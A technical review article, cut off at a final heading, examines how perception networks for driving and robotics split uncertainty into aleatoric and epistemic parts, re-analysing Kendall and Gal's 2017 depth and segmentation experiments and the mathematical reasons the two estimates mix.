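# Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in perception networks: what the evidence shows

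## The two kinds of uncertainty and how networks estimate them

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data, such as camera images or laser scans (lidar), into a description of a scene, including which objects it contains, where they are and how far away each surface is. Its predictions can be wrong, and a car or robot that acts on them needs some estimate of how wrong. Researchers commonly split that estimate into *aleatoric uncertainty*, which they attribute to noise or ambiguity in the data, and *epistemic uncertainty*, which they attribute to the model's lack of knowledge. They usually say that epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more training data, while aleatoric uncertainty remains however much is added. The *total uncertainty* is the uncertainty of the final prediction, and a *decomposition* is a formula that divides it into an aleatoric and an epistemic estimate.

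In *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Feng, Harakeh and colleagues (2020) expect high epistemic uncertainty when a detector encounters an object missing from its training data. One example could be a motorised tricycle, which is common in Asian cities but very rare in Western Europe. They expect high aleatoric uncertainty when a distant car reflects only a few lidar points or when a camera is used at night.

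In the definition, "remains" means that more training data would not remove the uncertainty. A second photograph from a better angle may well settle what the first left open, but it is a new input, not more training data. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible only relative to a given observation model. They also describe the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as a modelling convention rather than a property of the data, though this is much disputed.

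In practice, most authors attribute each estimate to particular causes. Kendall and Gal (2017), who combined both estimates in one vision model in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, gave sensor noise as an example of a cause of aleatoric uncertainty and held that epistemic uncertainty can identify inputs from outside the training data. Papers from 2026 still interpret the two in much the same way. *UECP* (2026), which covers cars that share what their sensors detect, attributes aleatoric uncertainty to sensor noise and measurement error, and epistemic uncertainty to limited data or gaps in coverage. *Uncertainty-Aware Gaussian Map for Vision-Language Navigation* (2026), which covers robots that follow spoken or written directions, adds occlusion and clutter to the aleatoric causes. Its epistemic causes include missing views and out-of-distribution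 inputs, meaning inputs from a source or class that the training data did not cover.

If the common reading is right, epistemic estimates should rise under *dataset shift*, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use, and aleatoric estimates should rise with sensor noise and ambiguity. Experiments can check both predictions.

### Why anyone wants two numbers

A system that only has to decide when to slow down could use total uncertainty alone. Separate estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty become useful when the system has to choose between different responses. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two images that a classifier cannot label. The first shows an unfamiliar object in plain view, so the sensible response is to ask a human or a better model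 that can identify it. In the second, something blocks the object from view. A human could not label that image either, so the sensible response is to take a new one. If the first image produces a high epistemic estimate and the second a high aleatoric one, the system can choose between these responses automatically.

*TRIAGE* (2026) builds the same idea into a robot controller. A high aleatoric signal makes the system try to recover a clean observation, while a high epistemic signal makes it adapt the way it controls its movements. (It gets the two signals from separate estimators and not from a decomposition: one measures how far the sensor readings lie from their normal range, the other how badly a model of the robot's motion predicts what happens next.)

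Separating the two kinds of uncertainty is also useful before deployment, for choosing training data. People can label only some of the images that a fleet of cars records, and labels help most where the model lacks knowledge, not where the image itself is too unclear. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) applied its decomposition to active learning, in which the model's uncertainty determines which examples are labelled next.

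These uses all require more than the two predictions above. Total uncertainty should rise for both the unfamiliar object and the hidden one, so it would satisfy both predictions without helping to choose between a colleague and a camera. The epistemic estimate must also stay constant when only the noise changes, and the aleatoric estimate must stay constant when only the model's knowledge changes. *Entanglement* occurs when an estimate of one kind of uncertainty responds to changes in the other kind.

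### Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and the variance head

Epistemic uncertainty is usually described as uncertainty about the network's weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well but may disagree on a new image. Bayesian statistics represents this with a posterior distribution, which assigns each setting a probability given the data. The ideal prediction averages over all the settings. Nobody can compute that average for a large network, so practical methods compare the outputs of a handful of settings.

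A *deep ensemble* does this most directly. Several networks train separately on the same task, and researchers treat their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes a recipe in which all members share one architecture and one training set, and differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they receive the examples. It recommends five members by default. Giving each member a different random sample of the data, which might be expected to make their disagreement more useful, made performance worse in the paper's experiments. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks need the rest. The method is meant to produce members that agree where the training data determine the answer and disagree where they don't.

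*Monte Carlo dropout* estimates epistemic uncertainty with a single network. During training, dropout switches off random units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training. In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, running the same image through the network many times, and using the spread of outputs as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. They argued that each random pattern of switched-off units amounts to one draw from an approximate posterior. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Müller, Rögelein and Stache, 2026) sets out this argument step by step. Feng and colleagues put the usual number of passes at 10 to 50; Müller and colleagues varied it from 5 to 20 and found that it mattered little. Variants switch off larger pieces, such as whole regions of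 a feature map or whole blocks of layers.

Deep ensembles have a better reputation than Monte Carlo dropout. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2019), in *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, trained networks on synthetic street scenes, tested them on real ones, and found that ensembles gave consistently more reliable uncertainty estimates than dropout. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) still treat ensembles as the gold standard. But ensembles require more computation. Yang, Popović and colleagues (2026), in *GroupEnsemble*, measured the difference on DETR, a family of transformer-based detectors. Using five ensemble members raised the running time of the decoder, which produces the detections, from 10.7 to 53.4 milliseconds. It also roughly doubled the number of parameters, and would have added far more if the members had not shared the part of the network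 that encodes the image. Monte Carlo dropout, with five passes run in parallel, took 18.4 milliseconds and added no parameters. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) describes repeated passes as unattractive for self-driving cars because of the added computation, and uses a single pass instead.

What a single pass can deliver is an aleatoric estimate, through a *variance head*: an extra output that predicts, for each input, the variance of the error. A network that estimates the position of a box edge then returns two numbers, a position μ and a variance σ². The training data contain no correct answers for σ², so the network has to learn it indirectly, from a loss function (the quantity that training minimises) that combines both outputs:

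loss = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

Here y is the true position. The first term shrinks as the predicted variance grows, which reduces the loss on examples that the network cannot predict accurately. The second term grows with the variance, which keeps the network from predicting a large variance for every example. If the edge lies 3 pixels from the prediction, a predicted variance of 1 gives a loss of 4.5 and a variance of 100 gives 2.35. The minimum loss, about 1.60, occurs at a variance of 9, which is the squared error. Over many images that the network treats as similar, the variance that minimizes the average loss is their average squared error, so the head learns to output large variances for the kinds of images where errors tend to be large.

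A classifier needs no extra head because it already outputs a probability for each class, and the standard cross-entropy loss rewards it for matching the frequencies in the data. If half of the blurred upright shapes in the training set are labeled "pedestrian" and half "signpost", the loss is lowest when the network outputs 0.5 for each. Researchers interpret this split in probability as aleatoric uncertainty.

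A variance head is known to miss the uncertainty that comes from a lack of training data, and Gustafsson and colleagues show this with a toy problem. They generated 1,000 points from a sine curve, with horizontal positions between −3 and 3 and noise that varied with position. A network with a variance head reproduced both the curve and the changing noise inside that range. Outside it, the network still predicted small variances, even though its curve was far from the true one. When they replaced the single network with 1,000 samples of weights from a Bayesian procedure that needs much more computation, the uncertainty also widened where there were no data. This is why a variance head or class probabilities are usually paired with an ensemble or dropout, with the first supplying the aleatoric estimate and the second the epistemic one.

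### Splitting a variance

For a quantity on a continuous scale, such as a coordinate or a depth, each of M ensemble members (or dropout passes) returns a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ². The combined prediction is the average of the means, μ̄, and its variance splits into two terms:

total = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The mean of the predicted variances estimates the aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the predicted means estimates the epistemic uncertainty.

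For example, three ensemble members might place the left edge of a pedestrian's box at 10, 12 and 14 pixels, with predicted variances of 4, 4 and 9. The aleatoric estimate is the average of those variances, (4 + 4 + 9)/3 = 5.67. The average position is 12, and the members lie 2, 0 and 2 pixels from it, so the epistemic estimate is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67. The total variance is 8.33 squared pixels, a standard deviation of about 2.9 pixels. This is commonly interpreted to mean that roughly two thirds of the uncertainty about the edge comes from the image and one third from the model.

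The epistemic estimate is rough with only three members. The formula above divides by M because we treat the three members as the complete mixture. To treat them as a sample from a larger population of possible networks, we would use the standard sample variance, which divides by M − 1 and gives 4 instead of 2.67.

The split is algebraically exact for any set of means and variances, but the names of its two terms rest on assumptions that may not hold. Calling the first term "aleatoric" assumes that the variance heads have learned only the noise in the data. Calling the second "epistemic" assumes that predictions from a few training runs vary about as much as predictions from the whole range of plausible models would.

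### Splitting an entropy

Class probabilities have no useful variance in this sense, so classification uses *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a probability distribution spreads over the possible answers. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H(p) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

and its unit is the bit. A certain answer has an entropy of 0 and an even choice between two answers has an entropy of 1. With p̄ for the average of the members' probabilities, the decomposition reads:

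H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + mutual information

The left side is the total uncertainty. The mean entropy of the individual predictions estimates the aleatoric part, and the *mutual information*, which is the total minus that mean, estimates the epistemic part. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) traces the formula to a classical result of information theory and describes it as widely applied in machine learning.

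Two members that classify "pedestrian or not" are enough to show how it behaves. The table gives each member's probability for "pedestrian" and the uncertainty estimates in bits.

| Outputs of the two members | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same average prediction and the same total uncertainty of one bit. In the first, both members make the same uncertain prediction, so the formula counts the whole bit as aleatoric. In the second, each member makes a fairly confident prediction, but the predictions conflict, so more than half of the bit counts as epistemic. The third row has the same aleatoric estimate as the second but no epistemic uncertainty, because the members' predictions are the same.

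*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes mutual information as the reduction in uncertainty about the label that would come from knowing the model's parameters. In the second row, an observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Learning which of the two members had the right weights would leave 0.47 bits, whichever member it was, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. In the first row, learning this would not reduce the uncertainty, because both members give the same prediction.

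A second way to separate the two uncertainties in classification follows the regression case. Kendall and Gal put a variance head on the raw class scores, which the network produces before converting them to probabilities. de Jong and colleagues call this approach *Gaussian logits*. The network predicts a mean and a variance for each score, and repeated runs yield an aleatoric variance and an epistemic variance by the same two averages as for the box edge. To turn either variance into one figure, the method draws random scores with that variance, converts them to probabilities, averages these, and takes the entropy. Each figure comes directly from its own variance, so the method needs no subtraction, and the two figures need not add up to the total.

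### What an object detector adds

An object detector returns a list of objects, each with a scored class label and a box defined by at least four coordinates. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that both the label and the box are uncertain. When a parked car hides a pedestrian's feet, for example, the class may be certain while the position of the feet is quite uncertain. Papers on detection call uncertainty about the class semantic and uncertainty about the box spatial. Each has an aleatoric and an epistemic component, so fully describing the uncertainty for one object in a camera image takes ten numbers, two for the class and two for each of the four box coordinates. The class figures are in bits and the box figures are in squared pixels, so they can't be added directly.

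Repeated runs are also harder to compare for object detectors than for image classifiers or segmentation networks. A classifier returns one set of probabilities per image and a segmentation network returns one per pixel, so the outputs of different runs correspond directly. A detector returns a list of boxes whose length and order may differ between runs, so some procedure has to match the boxes across runs before anyone can measure their spread.

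Yang and colleagues use a common procedure that sorts all boxes from all runs by confidence and goes down the list. A box joins an existing cluster if it has the same class label and overlaps the cluster enough; otherwise it starts a new one. The measure of overlap is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and the threshold is 0.7. The spread of the boxes in a cluster is the estimate of uncertainty in the object's position. Because the boxes come without predicted variances, this estimate covers only epistemic uncertainty.

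The matching rule affects the measured uncertainty. Two boxes of equal height, each 20 pixels wide and offset sideways by 4 pixels, share 16 pixels of width and together cover 24, so their IoU is 0.67. Under a threshold of 0.7 they count as two objects, and the spread excludes their disagreement. Two boxes 200 pixels wide with the same offset would still match. Matching by label can also hide disagreement. If three runs report a pedestrian and two report a cyclist in the same place, the rule forms two clusters, each unanimous about its class, so mutual information computed within each cluster misses the disagreement between them.

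Yang and colleagues also found errors in the other direction, where a cluster held more boxes than there were runs. This happened when one run reported the same object twice or when objects that stood close together were merged. When objects merge, the distance between them is counted as uncertainty about a single object. Limiting each cluster to one box per run increased false detections and made the results slightly worse, so they dropped the limit. Some runs also miss an object that others find, and a missing box adds nothing to the spread. To account for this, they scale down the object's confidence score, so an object that three of five query groups detect keeps 60% of its highest score.

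Feng and colleagues describe a design that avoids clustering. Many detectors make predictions at fixed grid positions, called anchors, so one can compare the runs anchor by anchor before merging any boxes. DETR detectors have no such grid, so their runs cannot be compared this way.

The way class scores are converted into an uncertainty score also affects what a published figure means. Some detectors give each class its own yes-or-no score instead of probabilities that sum to one across classes. For these detectors, Müller and colleagues average the entropy over all classes. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, a detector that is completely undecided about one class and sure about the other 79 would then score 1/80 of a bit. Müller and colleagues present their method as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, but their score is the entropy of the averaged prediction,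 which measures total uncertainty. Readers therefore cannot tell from a rise in this score alone which of the two kinds increased. Low-confidence boxes are also usually discarded before uncertainty is computed, and Müller and colleagues note that the evaluation is sensitive to the cut-off.

### Two ways to score an estimate

Nobody can observe the true aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty of an image, so researchers compare the estimates with quantities they can observe. *Rank correlation* measures how closely two quantities, such as the aleatoric estimate and the disagreement among human annotators, agree on the order of the same cases. It ranges from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order). *AUROC* is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case, such as an image from another dataset, above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both measures depend only on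 order, so an estimate that is ten times too large everywhere can still get a perfect score.

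## The 2017 depth and segmentation experiments behind the usual reading

In computer vision, the usual reading of the two estimates comes largely from Kendall and Gal's 2017 experiments. Kendall and Gal did not invent the terms, but *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) lists their paper among the works that popularized them in machine learning. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses the paper to illustrate that a model can produce the two estimates separately, and warns in a footnote that their faithfulness is "subject to evaluation". Kendall and Gal did some of that evaluation, and their results support the usual reading fairly well for depth but only partly for segmentation.

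### Models and data

Kendall and Gal tested segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, and depth regression, which estimates the distance at every pixel from a single photograph. Their main network was a DenseNet, in which layers receive the outputs of many earlier layers. It had 103 layers and 9.4 million parameters. They estimated epistemic uncertainty using Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes, each of which switched off units with a probability of 0.2. They estimated aleatoric uncertainty using a variance head, which predicted the variance of the depth in depth regression and of the class scores in segmentation.

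They used three datasets:

- CamVid has 367 training and 233 test images of streets, taken by day and at dusk, with 11 classes such as road, car and pedestrian.
- Make3D has 400 training and 134 test images of outdoor scenes, with depths from a laser scanner.
- NYUv2 has 1,449 images from 464 indoor scenes, with depth measurements and 40 classes.

Modelling uncertainty made the networks slightly more accurate. On CamVid, IoU averaged over classes was 67.1% for the plain DenseNet, 67.2% with dropout sampling, 67.4% with the variance head and 67.5% with both. Because the head helped more than dropout did, Kendall and Gal suggested that the training data had already removed most of the epistemic uncertainty. A difference of 0.2 points, with only 367 training images, is weak evidence for that. The head can also improve accuracy by making training less sensitive to bad labels, however much epistemic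 uncertainty remains.

The uncertainty maps largely matched the usual reading. In the depth images, the aleatoric estimate was high for distant points, reflective surfaces and the edges where one object hides another. The epistemic estimate was high for people, who were rare in the training set. But these were a few selected images, and the stronger evidence comes from two tests that Kendall and Gal ran over whole datasets.

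### Less training data and a foreign dataset

In the first test, Kendall and Gal trained the same kind of network on a quarter, a half or all of a dataset, then measured its aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty estimates on that dataset's usual test images. In the second, they ran the networks trained on outdoor images on NYUv2, a dataset of indoor images. On the usual reading, only the epistemic estimate should change in either test.

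The table gives each estimate averaged over all test pixels. "Own" means Make3D for depth and CamVid for segmentation. The epistemic figures for segmentation are in thousandths.

| Share of training data | Test images | Depth: aleatoric variance | Depth: epistemic variance | Segmentation: aleatoric entropy | Segmentation: epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | Own | 0.506 | 7.73 | 0.106 | 1.96 |
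| Half | Own | 0.521 | 4.38 | 0.156 | 1.66 |
| All | Own | 0.485 | 2.78 | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Quarter | NYUv2 | 0.388 | 15.0 | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| All | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 | 0.264 | 11.8 |

Kendall and Gal concluded that more data can explain away epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, and that only epistemic uncertainty increases for images unlike the training set. On their conference poster, they stated these conclusions without distinguishing between depth estimation and segmentation.

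The epistemic half of the claim fits the table well. On test images from the same dataset as the training images, the epistemic estimate falls each time training data are added. Going from a quarter of the data to all of it lowers the estimate by 64% for depth and 31% for segmentation. In all four comparisons, the estimate is higher on NYUv2 than on those test images.

### The aleatoric estimate did rise for segmentation

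For depth, the aleatoric estimate also behaves as claimed. It stays between 0.485 and 0.521 when models are tested on the dataset they were trained on. When the model trained on the full dataset is tested on NYUv2 instead, its aleatoric estimate falls only from 0.485 to 0.461, while its epistemic variance rises from 2.78 to 4.87.

In the segmentation experiment, the aleatoric entropy of the model trained on the full dataset rises from 0.111 on CamVid's road scenes to 0.264 on NYUv2's indoor scenes, about 2.4 times as high. The model trained on a quarter of the data shows nearly the same increase. The epistemic variance rises almost ninefold, from 1.36 to 11.8, but the two ratios are not a fair comparison of sensitivity because entropy has a maximum and variance does not. A system that treated high aleatoric uncertainty as a sign of a poor image might therefore request another photograph,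 when the actual problem is that the network was trained on road scenes and the image shows a room.

In the published reviews of Kendall and Gal's paper from the NIPS machine-learning conference, the third reviewer asked why the aleatoric estimate fell by about 20% on NYUv2 in one task and roughly doubled in the other. The second reviewer accepted both claims as experimentally validated. The published paper kept the general claim and did not discuss the difference.

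Kendall's blog post, *Bayesian deep learning for safe AI*, gives only depth results, so readers who came to the work through it would not have seen the problem. In the post, Kendall attributes the constant aleatoric variance to the model facing the "same problem with the same sensor". This seems inconsistent with the datasets. Make3D pairs outdoor photographs with laser measurements, while NYUv2 contains indoor images from a camera that also records depth. By the definition on the poster, a more precise sensor reduces aleatoric uncertainty, so there is no general reason for two datasets from different sensors to have the same amount of it.

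The steady aleatoric estimate for depth may even be a fault. Kendall and Gal found that this estimate grows with distance, and rooms are much shallower than outdoor scenes, where the evaluation included depths up to 70 metres. Networks trained and tested on NYUv2 had a typical error of about 0.5 metres, against about 4 metres for Make3D. Some of that difference will come from the models, but an estimate that tracked noise should still fall by far more than 5% indoors. A nearly unchanged estimate is compatible with a head that gives its usual outdoor output for images it cannot interpret.

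The sine-curve example of Gustafsson and colleagues already gave a reason not to trust a variance head in that situation. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) later introduced a method that estimates both uncertainties in a single pass. Its aleatoric estimates varied little inside the training range and much more outside it, and the paper's response to reviewers says that nobody should expect consistent aleatoric results where there are no training data. On this view, neither the flat depth figure nor the doubled segmentation figure is strong evidence about aleatoric uncertainty in rooms.

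For segmentation, it isn't clear what the right aleatoric value would be. A network trained on CamVid must assign every pixel of a sofa to one of 11 street classes, and neither more street photographs nor a better camera would determine which class is correct. The rise in entropy therefore contradicts the claim that the aleatoric estimate stays constant, but it doesn't show that the estimate differs from a true level of ambiguity.

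The first test has a smaller irregularity on CamVid, where the aleatoric entropy rises from 0.106 with a quarter of the data to 0.156 with half, then falls to 0.111 with all of it. At each step it changes by a larger percentage than the epistemic variance does. Kendall and Gal report no repeated runs or error bars, so this may be chance variation between training runs. If so, differences of 0.05 between two models are too small to interpret, though the rise on NYUv2 is about three times that size and appears in both models tested there.

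### Why no fixed threshold follows

Kendall and Gal recommended epistemic uncertainty for safety-critical systems, where the obvious way to use it is to raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. For depth, a threshold of 4 separates the fully trained model's average on Make3D (2.78) from its average on NYUv2 (4.87). But the models trained on a half and a quarter of Make3D average 4.38 and 7.73 on Make3D test images, so the same threshold would raise alarms for typical outdoor scenes. No single threshold works for all three models, because it would have to be above 7.73 to avoid these alarms and below 4.87 to flag NYUv2 for the fully trained model.

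This is to be expected if the estimate measures lack of knowledge. A poorly trained model has learned little about familiar scenes, and a well-trained one may have learned something that helps with unfamiliar ones. We therefore can't tell from a high value alone whether the model is poorly trained or the scene is unfamiliar. The groups are further apart for segmentation, where every average on familiar scenes is below 2 and both averages on NYUv2 are above 10, so a threshold of 5 would separate the averages for all the models.

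An engineer could instead set the threshold relative to each model's average epistemic variance on its own dataset. On NYUv2, the depth models' epistemic variance was 1.9 times that average when trained on a quarter of the data and 1.8 times when trained on all of it, so the ratio varied much less between models than the raw values did. These figures are averages over all pixels, so they do not show how much individual images from the two datasets overlap, or whether the threshold could tell them apart. Kendall and Gal report no AUROC or similar score for the task. They do note that Make3D has no labels beyond 70 metres and that these distances dominate the epistemic signal in its images, so an ordinary outdoor photograph with a long view could score higher than a photograph of a room.

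The NYUv2 rows for depth raise a further doubt. Training on all of Make3D instead of a quarter of it cut the epistemic variance on NYUv2 from 15.0 to 4.87, although neither model was trained on NYUv2. Kendall and Gal write in their caption that training data cannot explain away epistemic uncertainty for out-of-distribution images. The segmentation results fit this (10.9 and 11.8), but the depth results do not. Perhaps the extra outdoor images taught the network cues that also work indoors, or perhaps the dropout passes agreed more closely on wrong depths, which would make the lower variance dangerous. The model's error on NYUv2 would help to decide between these explanations, but the table leaves it blank for those rows, even though NYUv2 includes measured depths.

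### Each estimate can stand in for the other

Kendall and Gal also compared networks that estimated only one of the two kinds of uncertainty. They discarded the most uncertain pixels first and measured the network's accuracy on the rest. With either estimate, accuracy improved as they discarded more pixels, and the two curves were very similar. They took this to mean that the two kinds of uncertainty rank pixels similarly, and suggested that when a network models only one kind, it "attempts to compensate" for the other.

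Kendall gives examples of this in his doctoral thesis, also from 2017. He used dropout on SegNet, an earlier segmentation network, without a variance head. The resulting "model uncertainty" was high at the boundaries between classes, on distant or partly hidden objects, and on cyclists, who look like pedestrians. The 2017 paper assigns most of these cases to aleatoric uncertainty. So what a dropout estimate measures seems to depend on the network's other outputs. Similarly, a large spread in the box clusters of Yang and colleagues could reflect a hidden edge as easily as an unfamiliar object.

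However, the similar curves are weaker evidence than they may seem. Two scores with different rankings can produce the same curve, for example if one catches mistakes at object edges and the other catches as many mistakes on rare objects. The curves also come from networks that each estimated only one kind of uncertainty, so they don't show whether a single network estimating both would keep them separate.

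It is not entirely certain that the depth figures come from the combined model. The fully trained depth model in the table has a root-mean-square error of 3.87, which is the score Kendall and Gal report elsewhere for dropout alone, while the combined model scored 4.08. The segmentation accuracy does match the combined model's. Kendall and Gal do not explain the mismatch, which may be a slip. But if the two depth columns came from different networks, they would not test whether a single network can separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

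There is better evidence that having both estimates improves the final prediction. Kendall's thesis reports calibration errors on CamVid, which measure how far predicted probabilities are from the actual frequencies of correct labels. The error was 0.0050 for the ordinary network, 0.0070 with dropout alone, 0.0027 with the variance head alone and 0.0021 with both. These figures concern total uncertainty, though, and a network could have a well-calibrated total while dividing it wrongly between the two causes.

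### A road model in a living room

Moving a network from streets to rooms changes nearly everything, including the objects, distances, lighting and camera, so it is impossible to tell which difference changed either estimate. A self-driving car is more likely to encounter fog, a new city or an unusual vehicle on an otherwise ordinary road. An epistemic estimate that rises for a living room may not rise for any of these. Later work on dataset shift tests milder changes.

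The experiments with smaller training sets are more controlled. Using a quarter of CamVid or Make3D reduces the model's knowledge but leaves the cameras and labelling unchanged, so it fairly tests whether the aleatoric estimate responds to a lack of knowledge. For depth, the estimate hardly changed. But Kendall and Gal never ran the reverse experiment, in which only the noise changes. They could have blurred the images or corrupted a known share of the labels, keeping the amount of training data fixed, and then checked whether the aleatoric estimate rose while the epistemic one did not change. Without that experiment, their results cannot rule out that the epistemic estimate also responds to noise. Later experiments tested this by controlling data size and label noise separately.

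## Mathematical reasons why the two estimates mix

Kendall and Gal's aleatoric estimate rose on unfamiliar indoor images, and there are mathematical reasons to expect this kind of mixing. Some come from the formulas themselves and would remain even with the exact Bayesian posterior over a network's weights. Others come from the training or from approximating the posterior, for example by using five trained networks instead of averaging over all plausible ones. Better inference would remove only this second group.

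### The two parts share one ceiling

With K classes, total uncertainty cannot exceed log₂ K bits, the entropy of an even split over all of them. The aleatoric and epistemic estimates add up to the total and neither can be negative, so

epistemic ≤ log₂ K − aleatoric

An image with the highest possible aleatoric estimate must therefore have an epistemic estimate of zero. De Jong and colleagues call this a major limitation of the entropy decomposition and credit the point to *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022).

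Suppose two ensemble members are given a clear crop of an unfamiliar object and assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 that it is a pedestrian. The average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each member's entropy is 0.97 bits, so the formula classes 0.97 bits as aleatoric and 0.03 bits as epistemic. A system that relied on these numbers would take another photograph, even though the photograph was fine and the problem was that the members had not learned about such objects.

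The same difference between members' predictions also produces higher mutual information when the members are confident. Probabilities of 0.8 and 1.0 differ by as much as 0.4 and 0.6, but the first pair gives 0.11 bits of mutual information, nearly four times as much as the second. A fixed threshold on the epistemic estimate is therefore harder to reach when the members' predictions are close to an even split.

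The ceiling on total uncertainty rises with the number of classes. With CamVid's 11 classes it is 3.46 bits, so an aleatoric estimate of 1 bit leaves up to 2.46 bits for epistemic uncertainty. But this helps only when the probability spreads over many classes. If all the members place all their probability on "pedestrian" and "signpost", the two-class ceiling of 1 bit applies however many classes there are.

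A small ensemble adds another limit, because the mutual information of M members cannot exceed log₂ M, which is 2.32 bits for five members. An exact posterior would remove this limit but not the ceiling of log₂ K. The formula can still be useful despite that ceiling. Among the combinations that de Jong and colleagues tested, deep ensembles with the entropy decomposition separated the two uncertainties best, though imperfectly.

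### Conflict and ignorance

Wimmer and colleagues object to more than the ceiling. They treat a model's output as a belief about the true class probabilities. With two classes, this is a belief about one number, θ, the probability that the label is "pedestrian". They propose that uncertainty measures should never be negative and should behave as follows:

- The epistemic estimate is zero when the belief rests on a single value of θ.
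- The epistemic and total estimates are highest when every value of θ is equally likely.
- Both rise when the belief spreads out around the same average.
- The aleatoric and total estimates rise when the belief moves towards an even split between the classes.
- The epistemic estimate stays constant when the belief moves without changing its spread.

The entropy measures break several of these rules. If every value of θ is equally likely, a common way to represent complete ignorance, the formula gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. The epistemic estimate reaches its maximum of 1 bit for a belief that puts half its weight on θ = 0 and half on θ = 1. Someone with that belief is not completely ignorant, because they know that the label is not random. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses, not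 ignorance. Total entropy has a related weakness, because it depends only on the average of θ and is therefore 1 bit for both beliefs.

Some of Wimmer and colleagues' objections are weaker than others. To show that moving a belief changes its epistemic estimate, they compare uniform beliefs over 0.3–0.7 and 0.45–0.85, and give estimates of 0.04 and 0.08 bits. Recalculating the second value gives about 0.043, so the effect is small for this pair, though the two-member example above shows it clearly. They also claim that mutual information breaks the third rule, which appears to be a mistake. Spreading a belief while keeping the average of θ fixed leaves the total unchanged but lowers the average entropy of the individual hypotheses, because entropy is concave. Mutual information is the total minus this average, so it must rise. Their example compares beliefs with different averages of θ.

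A defender of mutual information can also reply that 0.28 bits is the correct expected reduction in uncertainty from learning the true θ, which would leave an average of 0.72 of the original 1 bit. Wimmer and colleagues accept this arithmetic but object to how the two numbers are commonly interpreted. The true aleatoric uncertainty could be anything from 0 to 1 bit, and 0.72 is an average over those possibilities, neither an upper nor a lower bound.

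### The aleatoric estimate under exact inference

These measures apply to any belief about θ, so an exact posterior has the same problem. For example, a model starts with the uniform belief and then receives ten labels for one kind of object. Bayes' rule can be solved exactly in this case and gives the following estimates in bits.

| Labels seen | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
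| None | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Five "pedestrian", five "not pedestrian" | 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Ten "pedestrian" | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

If the labels are truly a coin toss, the noise stays at 1 bit, yet the aleatoric estimate rises from 0.72 to 0.94 as training data are added. If the object is always a pedestrian, the noise stays at 0, yet the estimate falls from 0.72 to 0.36 as data are added. The aleatoric estimate therefore depends on how much the model has yet to learn, even when inference is perfect. With enough labels, it will converge to the true value if the model can represent the truth. The error is therefore largest when data are scarce, which is also when a user most needs to know how much of the uncertainty is epistemic.

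Wimmer and colleagues argue that no additive formula can avoid this if it also meets their other requirements. Before any training, the ideal total and epistemic estimates should both be at their maximum. If both use the same scale, subtracting the epistemic estimate from the total leaves zero for the aleatoric part, however noisy the data are. They suggest treating the difference as, at best, a lower bound on the true noise. The argument is valid, but it depends on their view that the uniform belief should get the maximum epistemic score.

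Their experiments show a similar drift in trained networks. They used two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (ten classes such as cats and ships). On each collection, they compared an ensemble of ten networks with the *Laplace approximation*, which trains one network and places a bell-shaped distribution over its weights, centered on their trained values. As the training set grew from 1% to 100% of the available images, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell in three of the four cases. It moved in the same direction as in the last row of the table, as one would expect if most of the images have one clear label.

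In another test, they trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them irregular polygons. The ensemble raised both estimates, while the Laplace approximation raised almost only the epistemic estimate. Both methods used the same formula, so the inference method also affects how much the estimates mix.

### How bias becomes noise

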